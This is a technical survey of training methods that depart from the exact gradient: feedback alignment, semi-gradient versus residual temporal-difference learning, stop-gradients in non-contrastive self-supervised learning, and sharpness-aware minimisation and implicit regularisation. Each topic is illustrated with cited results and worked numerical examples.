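A falling loss does not prove that the random feedback is helping, because the output layer still follows its exact gradient. Song, Xu and Lafferty (2021), in *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights*, studied two-layer networks with far more hidden units than training examples. They proved that the training error falls to zero exponentially fast, but that the forward weights do not align with the feedback weights. With n examples and p hidden units, the cosine of the angle between them is at most of order n/√p, which approaches zero as the network gets wider. Each forward weight stays close to its random starting value, and the starting weights are nearly perpendicular to the feedback weights. The output layer can still fit the data because it has so many random hidden features to combine. Penalising large output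 weights gradually removes their random starting values and restores alignment. Song and colleagues proved this for linear networks and observed it in simulations of nonlinear ones.

Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026), in *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, found a similar problem in deeper networks. They trained a residual network, in which each block adds its output to its input, on CIFAR-10 images. Backpropagation reached 60.7% accuracy, feedback alignment 34.5% and direct feedback alignment 29.7%. A control network whose blocks stayed at their random initial values, with only the input and output parts trained, reached 34.9%, so neither kind of random feedback had made the blocks more useful than leaving them untrained.

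The usual measure of alignment did not reveal the problem. The cosine between the feedback signal and the true gradient, averaged over layers, was 0.48 for feedback alignment and 0.19 for direct feedback alignment. In a related network with four blocks, feedback alignment had an average cosine of 0.23, but the value was 0.95 in the deepest block and only 0.01 in the shallowest. With direct feedback alignment, the true gradient in most layers was smaller than the tiny constant the software uses to avoid dividing by zero, so the cosine was meaningless there. The feedback had driven the network's activity up to about 10⁸, and the final normalisation layer, which divides by the size of the activity, had shrunk the gradient. A better test is to compare the trained network with one whose hidden layers are frozen.

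Even when random feedback trains the hidden layer, it may find a worse solution. Garg and Vempala (2021), in *How and When Random Feedback Works*, studied matrix factorisation, which is equivalent to training a two-layer linear network on uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. If the hidden layer is wide enough to represent the target exactly, feedback alignment finds an optimal solution. If the layer is too narrow, feedback alignment can end far from the optimum, while gradient descent still reaches it. Garg and Vempala describe this as the first proof of a separation between the two methods.

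For example, suppose the network has to multiply one input by 10 and another by 1, but has only one hidden unit. The best solution is to get the first input right and ignore the second, which gives an average squared error of 1 for inputs with variance 1. Starting from zero weights, feedback alignment ends with an error of 1.98 if the feedback weights are 1 and 1, and 50.5 if they are 0.1 and 1. In the second case, the hidden unit gives both inputs equal weight, and training stops there because the remaining errors cancel when they pass through the feedback weights. Garg and Vempala also proved that feedback alignment and backpropagation can learn nearly perpendicular hidden representations even when their errors are about the same.

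### From random feedback to learned feedback

Fixed random feedback has worked less well on larger tasks. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) found that feedback alignment did fairly well on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but reached 6.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 28.6% for backpropagation in the same network. Both figures are low partly because the network did not share weights across the image as convolutional networks do. Direct feedback alignment ran out of memory because it needs a large matrix from the output to every hidden layer.

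*Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (Akrout, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) tested two methods that almost closed the gap with backpropagation by letting the feedback weights B learn. The first, a "weight mirror", regularly feeds random noise x through a layer with forward weights W and observes the output y = Wx. If the entries of x are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the average of xyᵀ is σ²Wᵀ. Adding these products to B, with some decay to limit its growth, makes B proportional to Wᵀ. The second method, adapted from work by Kolen and Pollack in 1994, applies the same changes to W and Bᵀ and shrinks both by a fraction λ at each step. The changes cancel in the difference between W and Bᵀ, which is multiplied by 1 − λ at each step, so B approaches Wᵀ.

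On ImageNet with the 18-layer network ResNet-18, the mirror reached 69.8% accuracy and the Kolen–Pollack method 70.8%, against 69.9% for backpropagation. Fixed random feedback reached 2.6%. Its signals stayed more than 80 degrees from those of backpropagation in most layers, and at 80 degrees the guaranteed reduction in loss is only about 3% of the exact gradient's. The other two methods succeeded by making the feedback nearly correct, with the mirror keeping this angle below 25 degrees and the Kolen–Pollack method bringing it close to zero.

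The mirror's result has been hard to reproduce. In *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry*, Kunin, Nayebi and colleagues (2020) reached only 63.5% accuracy with the published settings, and 64.1% after trying 824 others. The same settings failed completely on other architectures. They explain this by analyzing a simplified layer, where the feedback weights grow without limit if the decay is too weak for the size of the layer's input and collapse to zero if it is too strong.

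In *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026) asked why fixed feedback stops aligning in deep networks. They measured how many independent directions 100 successive gradients covered in a network with four convolutional layers. The number was nearly 100 for backpropagation but fell to 12 for feedback alignment. Because most feedback alignment updates repeated the same few directions, the weights had little opportunity to align further.

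One remedy is the Muon optimiser, which gives equal weight to all the directions present in an update. Another is batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity and tends to keep the units from all responding alike. Muon alone raised the network's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 58.3% to 69.8%. Restricting Muon to a few directions, while keeping the size of the update the same, removed much of the benefit. Adding random noise to ordinary updates did not help, so the extra directions have to come from the learning signal. On ImageNet, Muon and batch normalisation together raised AlexNet's accuracy from 0.1% to 20.2%, still far below backpropagation.

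*Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) extends the learned approach. A fixed matrix sends back the same signal for a given output error whatever the hidden activity is, whereas the true derivative depends on that activity. Lin and colleagues therefore attached a small two-layer network to each hidden layer, trained it to predict the label, and used its derivative to carry the output error back. For the ImageNet tests, they divided the main network into three modules and used exact backpropagation inside each one, which is easier than sending approximate feedback to every layer. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a 32-layer network fell from 85.4% with 4 modules to 81.5% with 16, compared with 92.2% for backpropagation.

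The table compares each method's ImageNet accuracy with that of backpropagation in the same network. Boeshertz and colleagues obtained their figures with both remedies applied, including the figures for backpropagation.

| Source | Network | Backpropagation | Fixed random feedback | Copied or learned feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartunov and colleagues | Locally connected | 28.6% | 6.9% | – |
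| Akrout and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 69.9% | 2.6% | 60.8% (signs), 69.8% (mirror), 70.8% (Kolen–Pollack) |
| Akrout and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 77.1% | 1.1% | 66.2% (signs), 76.6% (mirror), 76.1% (Kolen–Pollack) |
| Boeshertz and colleagues | AlexNet | 56.6% | 20.2%, or 26.2% direct | – |
| Boeshertz and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 68.2% | 27.4%, or 17.6% direct | – |
| Lin and colleagues | ResNet-32, 3 modules | 69.2% | 44.2% direct | 61.3% |
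| Lin and colleagues | ViT-Tiny, 3 modules | 73.6% | 0.7% direct | 66.3% |

### Has it ever beaten backpropagation?

The few results that seem to favour the wrong gradient do not show that random feedback is more accurate than well-tuned backpropagation. The Kolen–Pollack method led backpropagation by 0.9 points on ResNet-18, where each figure had a standard error of 0.4 points, and trailed it by 1.0 point on ResNet-50. Lin and colleagues' method scored 61.7% against backpropagation's 61.3% with AlexNet on CIFAR-100, and 93.5% against 93.4% with a small network on photographs of house numbers. These are averages of three runs, and the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. With AlexNet on CIFAR-10, backpropagation led by 3.6 points. The feedback in all these cases was learned, so even larger differences would be little evidence about random feedback.

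Boeshertz and colleagues also report a larger apparent advantage for feedback that really is random. On STL-10, a benchmark with few labelled images, AlexNet reached 76.4% with feedback alignment and both remedies, compared with 71.1% for plain backpropagation. But backpropagation with the same remedies reached 86.1%, so the gain came from the optimiser and the normalisation.

Random feedback may be more promising for continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Boeshertz and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Folchini, Arora and Goldt as showing an advantage for feedback alignment there. That is plausible, since Garg and Vempala showed that random feedback can lead to very different representations. For ordinary accuracy, though, the evidence mostly shows that a very wrong gradient can be good enough in small networks, not that it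 is better than the true one.

### Reasons to use it anyway

Much of the interest in random feedback comes from neuroscience. Backpropagation would require the brain to copy the strength of every forward connection to a separate feedback connection, and keep the copy up to date. Biologists know of no mechanism that could do this. Chemical signals travel backwards along nerve fibres, but Lillicrap and colleagues note that they are orders of magnitude too slow. Feedback alignment shows that useful learning is possible without such copying. However, Bartunov and colleagues point out that the brain would still need a separate pathway to carry positive and negative errors without disturbing the neurons' ordinary activity.

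The other reason is hardware. In backpropagation, each layer has to wait for the error from the layers after it, whereas direct feedback can reach all layers at once. For ResNet-32, Lin and colleagues estimated that a backward pass would take 3.45 milliseconds with backpropagation, 0.24 with direct feedback alignment and 0.78 with their own method. These estimates count only the slowest layer, as if all layers ran in parallel, so the actual saving depends on the machine. Fixed random feedback also suits optical processors, which can scatter light to multiply by a random matrix.

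Most current hardware favors backpropagation. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural network models and training methods, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) found that the largest systems still rely on backpropagation or methods close to it. They attribute this partly to the chips, which handle large blocks of dense matrix arithmetic more efficiently than sparse, independent updates.

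## Why do some methods leave out part of the gradient?

Feedback alignment replaces part of the chain rule with random numbers. Other methods leave out part of it by treating a quantity that depends on the parameters as a constant in the backward pass. Programmers call this operation a stop-gradient.

Methods often leave out part of the gradient to save computation or reduce noise. Meta-learning looks for starting parameters from which a few gradient steps solve a new task. Its first-order version ignores how those steps depend on the starting parameters, which avoids second derivatives. This changed accuracy by less than one point when Finn, Abbeel and Levine tested it in 2017. Score distillation, which Poole and colleagues introduced in 2022, adjusts a 3D scene until pictures of it score well under an image generator. It skips the derivative of the generator's network because that derivative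 takes a lot of computation and is unreliable when the picture contains little noise.

Leaving out a term can also change what a method learns, as when policy-gradient programs drop the factor that gives later decisions less weight. In value learning and self-supervised learning, this change usually helps. The exact gradient takes little more computation in these cases, but it leads to the minimum of a loss that nobody wants to minimise for its own sake.

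### Predicting future reward

The value of a state is the average total reward that follows when a given policy acts from there on. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its size, where γ is a discount factor such as 0.99. A program could learn values by waiting until the end of each run and fitting its predictions to the totals. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates after every step instead. When the policy moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the method compares the prediction v(s) with r + γv(s′), which uses the prediction for the next state in place of the rewards still to come. The difference is the TD error:

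δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s).

The update moves v(s) towards the target r + γv(s′):

w ← w + ηδ∇v(s).

If the target were a constant, this would be a step along the exact gradient of ½δ². But v(s′) depends on the parameters w too, so it is only a semi-gradient. Leemon Baird proposed following the exact gradient in 1995, a method known as the residual gradient:

w ← w + ηδ(∇v(s) − γ∇v(s′)).

The extra term also adjusts the next state's prediction to agree with the previous state's. This is strange because the later prediction is usually better informed. *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that most deep reinforcement learning, including DQN, SAC and PPO, learns values with semi-gradients, which leave out this term.

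Minimising the squared TD error can give wrong predictions even in a small example. State A leads equally often to B or C, and the run then ends with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. There is no discounting (γ = 1), and a table stores a separate prediction for each state. The true values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and TD learning converges to them. Minimising the squared TD error instead gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25. The average squared errors over the two steps of a run add up to 0.125 for these predictions and 0.25 for the true values.

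The prediction for B affects both the error on the step from A to B and the error on the step from B to the reward of 1. The sum of their squares is smallest when the prediction is halfway between 0.5 and 1. The semi-gradient leaves out the first error when it updates B, so the prediction moves to 1. If a program started at the minimum of the stated loss and followed the average semi-gradient, every small step would increase that loss until the predictions were right.

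### Two samples of the next state

Part of the problem is that the error is squared before it is averaged. At the true values, a step out of A gives an error of +0.5 or −0.5. These errors average to zero, so the prediction for A is as good as it can be, but their squares average to 0.25. The squared TD error therefore includes the variance of what happens next, and training can reduce it by moving the predictions for B and C closer together than their true values.

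The average TD error in a state, called the Bellman error, is zero in every state at the true values, so its square looks like a better loss. The gradient of that square is, up to a constant, the average of δ times the average of ∇δ. A program that computes both factors from the same next state gets the average of their product instead, which brings the variance back. Baird's remedy is to draw two independent next states from the same state and use one for each factor. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020) write out this update beside the ordinary one in *Reinforcement Learning*. In the example, the errors from A then average to zero whatever the other sample is, and the values of B and C go to 1 and 0.

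Sampling a second next state requires a simulator that the program can rewind. A robot in the physical world reaches one next state and cannot go back for another. One sample is enough when the same state and action always lead to the same next state. For language models, *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) avoids the second sample by measuring consistency over a whole generated answer, and it needs only one answer per prompt.

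### Is the Bellman error the right thing to minimise?

The exact gradient can lead to worse predictions even when the sampling problem is solved. Suppose A is really two states, one that always leads to B and one that always leads to C, and the network receives the same input for both. Every transition is now deterministic, so a second sample of the next state would equal the first. The Bellman error is therefore the same as the TD error, and its minimum is again at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25. Following the semi-gradient still gives 0.5, 1 and 0, the best predictions available. The data look the same as before even though the Bellman error has a different minimum, so no amount of data can show which predictions minimise it.

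Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, found two further problems that do not depend on states looking alike. The Bellman error in a state equals the value error there minus γ times the average value error in the next state, so errors in the same direction cancel. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 in every state leaves a Bellman error of only 1. If the average size of the Bellman error is 1, the average size of the value error can be anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

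The same cancellation makes the residual gradient slow. For example, two states might lead to each other, with γ = 0.99 and both predictions updated at each step. The curvature of the loss is then 0.0001 in the direction where the two predictions are wrong by the same amount, and 3.96 in the direction where they are wrong by opposite amounts. This is a long valley like the one in the first section, but with a flatter floor. At a step size of 0.5, close to the largest stable one, the residual gradient removes 0.005% of a shared error per step. The semi-gradient is stable at a step size of 1, where it removes 1% per step.

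The other problem with residual methods is missing data. Suppose a data set contains one transition, from s₀ to s₁ with no reward, and nothing about what happens after s₁. Any prediction C for s₀ has a Bellman error of zero as long as the prediction for s₁ is C/γ. Residual methods adjust both predictions, so they can reach zero loss without learning anything about the true value.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots by training a network to predict the values of an expert policy. They compared Bellman residual minimisation, which follows the exact gradient, with fitted Q-evaluation, which holds the target fixed. The simulator was deterministic, so one sample of the next state was enough. They also varied the data, using runs of the expert and of noisier versions of it. The table shows results for two of the robots, with value error given as a fraction of the average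 true value.

| Robot and data | Residual: squared Bellman error | Residual: value error | Fixed target: squared Bellman error | Fixed target: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert's own runs | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, expert's own runs | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
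| Humanoid, noise 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the Humanoid with noise of 0.1, the residual method's Bellman error was about 260 times lower than the fixed target's, but its value error was 23 times higher. The fixed target gave the lower value error on every noisy data set for all five robots. On the expert's own runs, the residual method was only slightly worse, and within each method, a lower Bellman error went with a lower value error. So the exact gradient is usable when the data come from the policy being evaluated, but it fails when they come from elsewhere, which is common because most programs reuse old data.

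Holding the target fixed works, even though it doesn't minimise the loss, because replacing every prediction with the average of r + γv(s′) shrinks the largest value error to at most γ times its former size. Fitted Q-evaluation makes progress by approximating that replacement repeatedly, each time by ordinary regression onto a fixed target. Fujimoto and colleagues found that its loss was no better than the Bellman error as a measure of accuracy, so a developer cannot judge either fitted Q-evaluation or Bellman error minimisation by its loss.

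DQN, which learned to play Atari games in the 2010s, uses the same technique. It computes its targets with an older copy of the network, which it updates at intervals. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is a compromise between targets that change at every step, which can make learning unstable, and targets that never change, which prevent learning from progressing.

Moving targets also cause problems for momentum, which works well in supervised learning. In TD learning, momentum keeps using old gradients computed from targets that have since changed. *Correcting Momentum in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2021) corrects the old gradients for this change. The correction made value predictions significantly more accurate on a small control task, but did not help with ordinary regression and image classification, where the targets are fixed.

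### When the semi-gradient diverges

The case for the exact gradient is that the semi-gradient may not converge. Suppose a network has one parameter w and predicts a value of w for one state and 2w for the next, with no rewards, so the correct w is 0. If the data contain only the transition from the first state to the second, the TD error is (2γ − 1)w, and each semi-gradient step multiplies w by 1 + η(2γ − 1). With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, w grows by 9.8% per step and is more than 11,000 times its starting value after 100 steps. A smaller step size slows this growth but doesn't stop it. The exact, or residual, gradient multiplies w by 1 − η(2γ − 1)², about 0.904, at each step, so w goes to zero.

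The divergence again comes from the data, which leaves out transitions from the second state. If every visit to that state were followed by a transition to an end state whose value is zero, the updates from that transition would pull w down faster than the others push it up. Divergence requires shared parameters, targets built from the network's own predictions, and data from a policy other than the one being evaluated. Baird constructed a seven-state case with all three in which semi-gradient updates diverge even without noise, although the network can represent the true values exactly.

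*Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) bases its argument for residual methods on such failures. A residual gradient computed from valid samples is the true gradient of a fixed function, so under mild conditions it converges to a local minimum, even with nonlinear networks and data from other policies. This is an advantage, but the guarantee covers only the stated loss, and the Humanoid results show that converging on that loss can do little to improve the learned values.

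*Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (Lee and Yang, 2026) extends the guarantees from predicting values to finding the best policy. The target then contains the maximum over possible next actions, so the loss has corners and may have several stationary points. Lee and Yang prove that, for predictions that are linear in the parameters, a suitable form of gradient descent still approaches stationary points, whereas the usual alternative, projected value iteration, may not converge. If they replace the maximum with a smooth approximation, ordinary gradient descent also approaches stationary points. When a table stores every prediction separately, the only stationary point is the correct solution.

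Lee and Yang also show that if training stops early, no prediction is further from the optimal value than the length of the vector of Bellman errors divided by 1 − γ. When γ = 0.99, this bound is 100 times the length of the vector, the same factor as in Fujimoto and colleagues' analysis. But Lee and Yang's loss covers every state and action and uses the exact transition probabilities, so it avoids both missing data and the need for two samples. Even so, they describe the method as slower than value iteration in the tabular case and often less efficient in practice. They also cite small examples from Scherrer (2010) in which either approach can give the better values.

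Gradient TD methods instead keep the exact gradient and change the loss. They minimise the projected Bellman error, which includes only the part of the error that the predictions could represent. In the example where two states look like A, their errors of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel under this measure, so the loss is zero when the predictions are 0.5, 1 and 0. For linear predictions, these methods look for the same solution as the semi-gradient and have stronger guarantees, but they require training a second set of parameters.

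Settai (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, gives the first guarantee that the final parameters of semi-gradient TD converge for two-layer networks in the mean-field regime when noise is added to the updates. This regime is an idealisation in which the network has very many hidden units. The guarantee does not cover deep networks learning from old data, so practitioners still rely on delayed targets and experience.

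### Two views of one image

In self-supervised learning, the stated loss has an even worse minimum. The aim is to train an image network without labels so that its output, called a representation, is useful for other tasks. A common approach takes two random crops of the same photo, changes their colours, and trains the network to give both crops similar representations. Researchers then freeze the network and test how well a linear classifier can recognise objects from the representations.

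A network can minimize this loss by giving every image the same useless representation. Contrastive methods prevent this collapse by also pushing the representations of different images apart. BYOL, from DeepMind, and SimSiam, from Facebook AI Research, both appeared in 2020 and omitted this step. In SimSiam, an encoder turns the two views into vectors z₁ and z₂, and a small extra network, the predictor, turns z₁ into p₁. The loss is minus the cosine of the angle between p₁ and z₂, averaged with the same quantity for the views swapped. A stop-gradient treats z₂ as a constant, so training moves p₁ towards z₂ but not the reverse. BYOL works similarly, but computes z₂ with a slowly moving average of the encoder's past weights.

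Xinlei Chen and Kaiming He, who designed SimSiam, trained it on ImageNet for 100 epochs with and without the stop-gradient, keeping everything else the same. Accuracy was 67.7% with the stop-gradient and 0.1% without it, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Without the stop-gradient, training followed the exact gradient, and the loss fell quickly to −1, its lowest possible value. Removing the predictor also gave 0.1%, even with the stop-gradient in place, and a predictor fixed at its random starting weights gave 1.5%.

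A model with two numbers reproduces most of this. Let each view be a single number x, with an average square of 1.25 and an average product of 1 between two views of the same image. The encoder multiplies x by w, and the predictor multiplies the result by a. With a squared-error loss, the average loss is

½w²(1.25a² − 2a + 1.25).

The bracket is positive for every a, so the exact gradient always shrinks w, and training ends at w = 0, where every image gives the same output. With a stop-gradient on the second view, the gradient for w becomes aw(1.25a − 1), and the one for a is w²(1.25a − 1). Both are zero at a = 0.8, whatever w is. Once a reaches 0.8, w stops shrinking, although a smaller w would still lower the loss. Without a predictor, a is fixed at 1 and the gradient for w is 0.25w, so w shrinks to zero despite the stop-gradient. The real method compares the directions of the outputs rather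 than their lengths, so its collapse looks different, but it also needs both the predictor and the stop-gradient to prevent it.

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, analysed linear networks of this kind with many dimensions and found that the predictor comes to line up with the correlations among the encoder's outputs. To test this, they computed a linear predictor directly from those correlations instead of training one. On ImageNet it did about as well as a trained two-layer predictor, and it beat a trained linear one by 2.5 points after 300 epochs. This is good evidence for the account, because a wrong theory would have been unlikely to produce a working predictor.

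Other explanations have done less well. Some early attempts to reproduce BYOL collapsed without batch normalisation, so people suspected that batch normalisation was implicitly comparing the images in a batch. But Richemond and colleagues trained BYOL without any batch statistics and reached 73.9%, against 74.3% for the original. Chen and He suggested that SimSiam alternates between fitting the network to fixed targets and recomputing the targets, much as fitted Q-evaluation does. Refreshing the targets only every 10 or 100 steps gave 68.7% and 68.9%, slightly better than the 68.1% from refreshing them at every step, so the description seems apt. But it does not explain why training avoids identical representations, which would also be a stable outcome of that alternation.

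Even poor targets can help a network learn. When BYOL's target network was fixed at its random starting weights, the network trained to predict its outputs reached 18.8% accuracy, compared with 1.4% for the random network's own representation. BYOL then improves the targets during training by gradually averaging the trained network's weights into the target network.

In 2025, Ponce, Terver and colleagues removed several assumptions from the linear theory in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*. They proved that in the linear case following the exact gradient always leads to collapse, while the resting points under a stop-gradient or a moving average are generally stable. They also showed that neither procedure minimises the original loss or, in general, any other smooth function.

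As with value learning, changing the loss can make the exact gradient useful again. VICReg, from 2021, adds terms that keep the entries of the representation varied and uncorrelated, and needs no stop-gradient. It reached 73.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74.3% for BYOL with the same type of network and length of training. Balestriero and LeCun's *LeJEPA* (2025) adds a single term that pushes the representations towards a standard normal distribution. It trains without a stop-gradient or a moving-average teacher, and reached 79% with a much larger network.

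## Can a less faithful descent of the training loss generalise better?

In value learning and self-supervised learning, the minimum of the stated loss can be a bad model. Ordinary supervised learning has a milder problem. A large network can usually fit its training data almost perfectly at many parameter settings, some of which lead to far more mistakes on new data than others. The training loss is about the same at all of them, so the path that training takes determines which one it reaches. A method that follows the training loss less faithfully might therefore reach a setting that generalises better.

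### Sharpness-aware minimisation

An old idea is that flat minima generalise (do well on new data) better than sharp ones. If the minimum of the loss on new data is slightly shifted from the training minimum, the shift raises the loss more at a sharp minimum, where the loss climbs steeply, than at a flat one.

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned this into a training method, SAM. Its goal is to minimise the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the parameters w. One step goes as follows:

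1. Compute the gradient ∇L(w) on a minibatch.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρ∇L(w)/|∇L(w)|, which is roughly the worst point nearby.
3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Go back to w and subtract η times the gradient from step 3.

For example, let the loss at x be the smaller of 50x² and ½(x − 3)². It has a sharp minimum at 0, in a pit that extends from −0.33 to 0.27, and a flat minimum at 3. The training loss is zero at both. If the loss on new data is the same curve shifted by 0.1, the new loss is 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.005 at x = 3.

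Suppose training starts at x = 0.01 with a step size of 0.019. The exact gradient in the pit is 100x, so each step of gradient descent multiplies x by −0.9, and x settles at 0. With ρ = 0.05, SAM uses the slope at 0.06, which is 6, instead of the slope at 0.01, which is 1, and moves x to −0.104. The next three steps take x to 0.189, −0.265 and 0.333, which is outside the pit, and about 200 more bring it to the flat minimum. Moving uphill by ρ changes the slope by ρ times the curvature, so the change is a hundred times larger in the pit than in the basin. The escape also depends on the step size. With a step size of 0.01, SAM bounces between −0.05 and 0.05 forever.

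SAM needs two backward passes per step, so Foret and colleagues ran ordinary training for twice as many epochs. In the CIFAR experiments, they also tuned the learning rate for ordinary training and reused it for SAM, which favours ordinary training. On ImageNet, a 50-layer ResNet had a test error of 21.4% after 200 epochs with SAM and 22.3% after 400 epochs without it. For a 152-layer network, the errors were 19.2% after 100 epochs with SAM and 20.3% after 200 without it. On CIFAR-100, SAM lowered the error of a wide ResNet from 18.8% to 16.5%. The gain was much larger when many training labels were wrong. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels changed at random, SAM raised accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 68.8% to 93.4%.

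The SAM update is neither the true gradient of the training loss nor the exact gradient of SAM's own objective. The uphill move depends on w, but Foret and colleagues left that dependence out of the derivative to save computation. When they restored it in one CIFAR-10 experiment, the test error got worse, and they could not explain why. Taking five uphill steps instead of one to search for the worst nearby point left the CIFAR-10 error at 2.77%. Solving SAM's stated problem more accurately therefore brought little or no benefit.

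### The bias of finite steps

Ordinary gradient descent also strays from the path of steepest descent. Infinitely small steps would trace a smooth curve called the gradient flow, but a finite step goes straight ahead while the curve bends away. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that, to first order in η, the finite steps follow the gradient flow of a different loss,

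L + (η/4)|∇L|².

Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of L. Over a time η, the flow of L changes w by −η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L, plus terms of order η³. The second term arises because the gradient changes along the path. A gradient step lacks this term because it uses only the gradient at the starting point. Adding the penalty (η/4)|∇L|² to L cancels the term, since the penalty's gradient is (η/2)H∇L and so contributes −(η²/2)H∇L over the same time. For L = ½x² and η = 0.1, a gradient step multiplies x by 0.9, the flow of L by 0.9048, and the flow of the modified loss by 0.9003.

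Every step here uses the exact gradient. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the update equals −η∇L and that the penalty appears only when the update is compared with the continuous flow.

The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it leaves the global minima where they are. Barrett and Dherin also show that it does not help descent escape a local minimum. The penalty can only change which of many equally good minima training reaches. They illustrate this with a model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. If the correct product is 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)², and every point with ab = 1 is a minimum. Starting from a = 2 and b = 0, very small steps lead to a minimum where the largest curvature is 4.47, and steps of size 0.3 lead to one where it is 4.14.

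### What minibatches add

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to minibatches. They assumed that each pass uses every example once, and averaged over the possible orders of the minibatches. The average result of a pass then follows the flow of

L + (η/4)|∇L|² + (η/4) × the average of |∇Lₖ − ∇L|²,

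where Lₖ is the loss on minibatch k. The last term penalises parameters at which the minibatches disagree about the gradient. For small batches of size B, it grows in proportion to η/B. Unlike the penalty for full-batch descent, it can move the minimum, unless the network fits every example.

Smith and colleagues tested whether this penalty explains why large step sizes often generalise better. Without an explicit penalty, the step size that gave a wide ResNet its best test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 16 times the one that gave the best training accuracy. After they added the penalty to the loss, a single step size gave the best training and test accuracy. The best weight for the penalty also equalled the best step size for ordinary training, as the theory predicts.

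Another experiment replaced each step with 16 smaller steps on the same minibatch. For the same total movement, this leaves the random noise unchanged to first order but makes the penalty 16 times weaker. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%, so the benefit seems to come from the systematic bias rather than the random noise. The theory assumes that the step size times the number of minibatches per pass is small, which is rarely true in practice, and it doesn't cover step sizes close to instability.

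Noise in the labels can have a similar effect. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* that once a network fits its training data, adding fresh random noise to the labels at every step penalises how sensitive its outputs are to its parameters.

### Removing the noise

If the bias is what helps, a developer should be able to add it deliberately and train without the noise. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tried this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) by training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with the gradient of all 50,000 images at every step.

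| Training method | Passes through the data | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with clipping | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with clipping, the minibatch penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The first full-batch run was 20 points behind SGD, but it had made only 300 updates. Longer training and clipping recovered 18 of those and brought the training loss close to that of SGD. So most of the gap came from failing to minimise the training loss rather than from generalising worse. Clipping the full-batch gradient only limited the length of each step.

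The penalty and the higher learning rate together added the last two percentage points of accuracy. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty slightly lowered accuracy. Adding the penalty to SGD made no significant difference, which fits the theory that SGD already includes it. Making the full-batch gradient less accurate with random noise was not a substitute. Two simple kinds of noise, added to the original full-batch run, gave accuracies of 61.4% and 79.3%.

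These runs still cropped and flipped the images at random. To remove this source of noise, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of every image in advance and trained on that fixed set. The full-batch method reached 95.11% and SGD reached 95.20%. Minibatch noise is therefore unnecessary for good generalisation on this benchmark, and following an almost exact gradient of a better loss works about as well as SGD. SGD is still the practical choice, since the full-batch method needed ten times as many passes through the data and extra computation for the penalty.

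SAM is closely related to this penalty. To first order in ρ, its update is the gradient of L + ρ|∇L|, so it penalises the length of the gradient, not its square. Both methods work better on small groups of examples. Foret and colleagues got lower test errors when they computed the uphill move separately for smaller groups, and Geiping and colleagues gained 0.3 points by applying the penalty to blocks of 32 images instead of 128. SAM gave no significant improvement on the full batch.

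### Is flatness the reason?

None of this proves that flatness itself makes minima generalise better. In the model with two weights, a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same output for every input, but the largest curvature is 2 at the first and 100 at the second. Dinh and colleagues made this objection for deep networks in 2017, showing that rescaling the parameters of a network that generalises well can make it arbitrarily sharp. However, *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) cites a large comparison by Jiang and colleagues in which measures of sharpness correlated with generalisation better than any others.

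Later work used sharpness measures that rescaling cannot change. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that even these are poor indicators of generalisation. The correlation was clearly positive in restricted settings, such as ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with one combination of data augmentations, but disappeared when the comparison included all the models.

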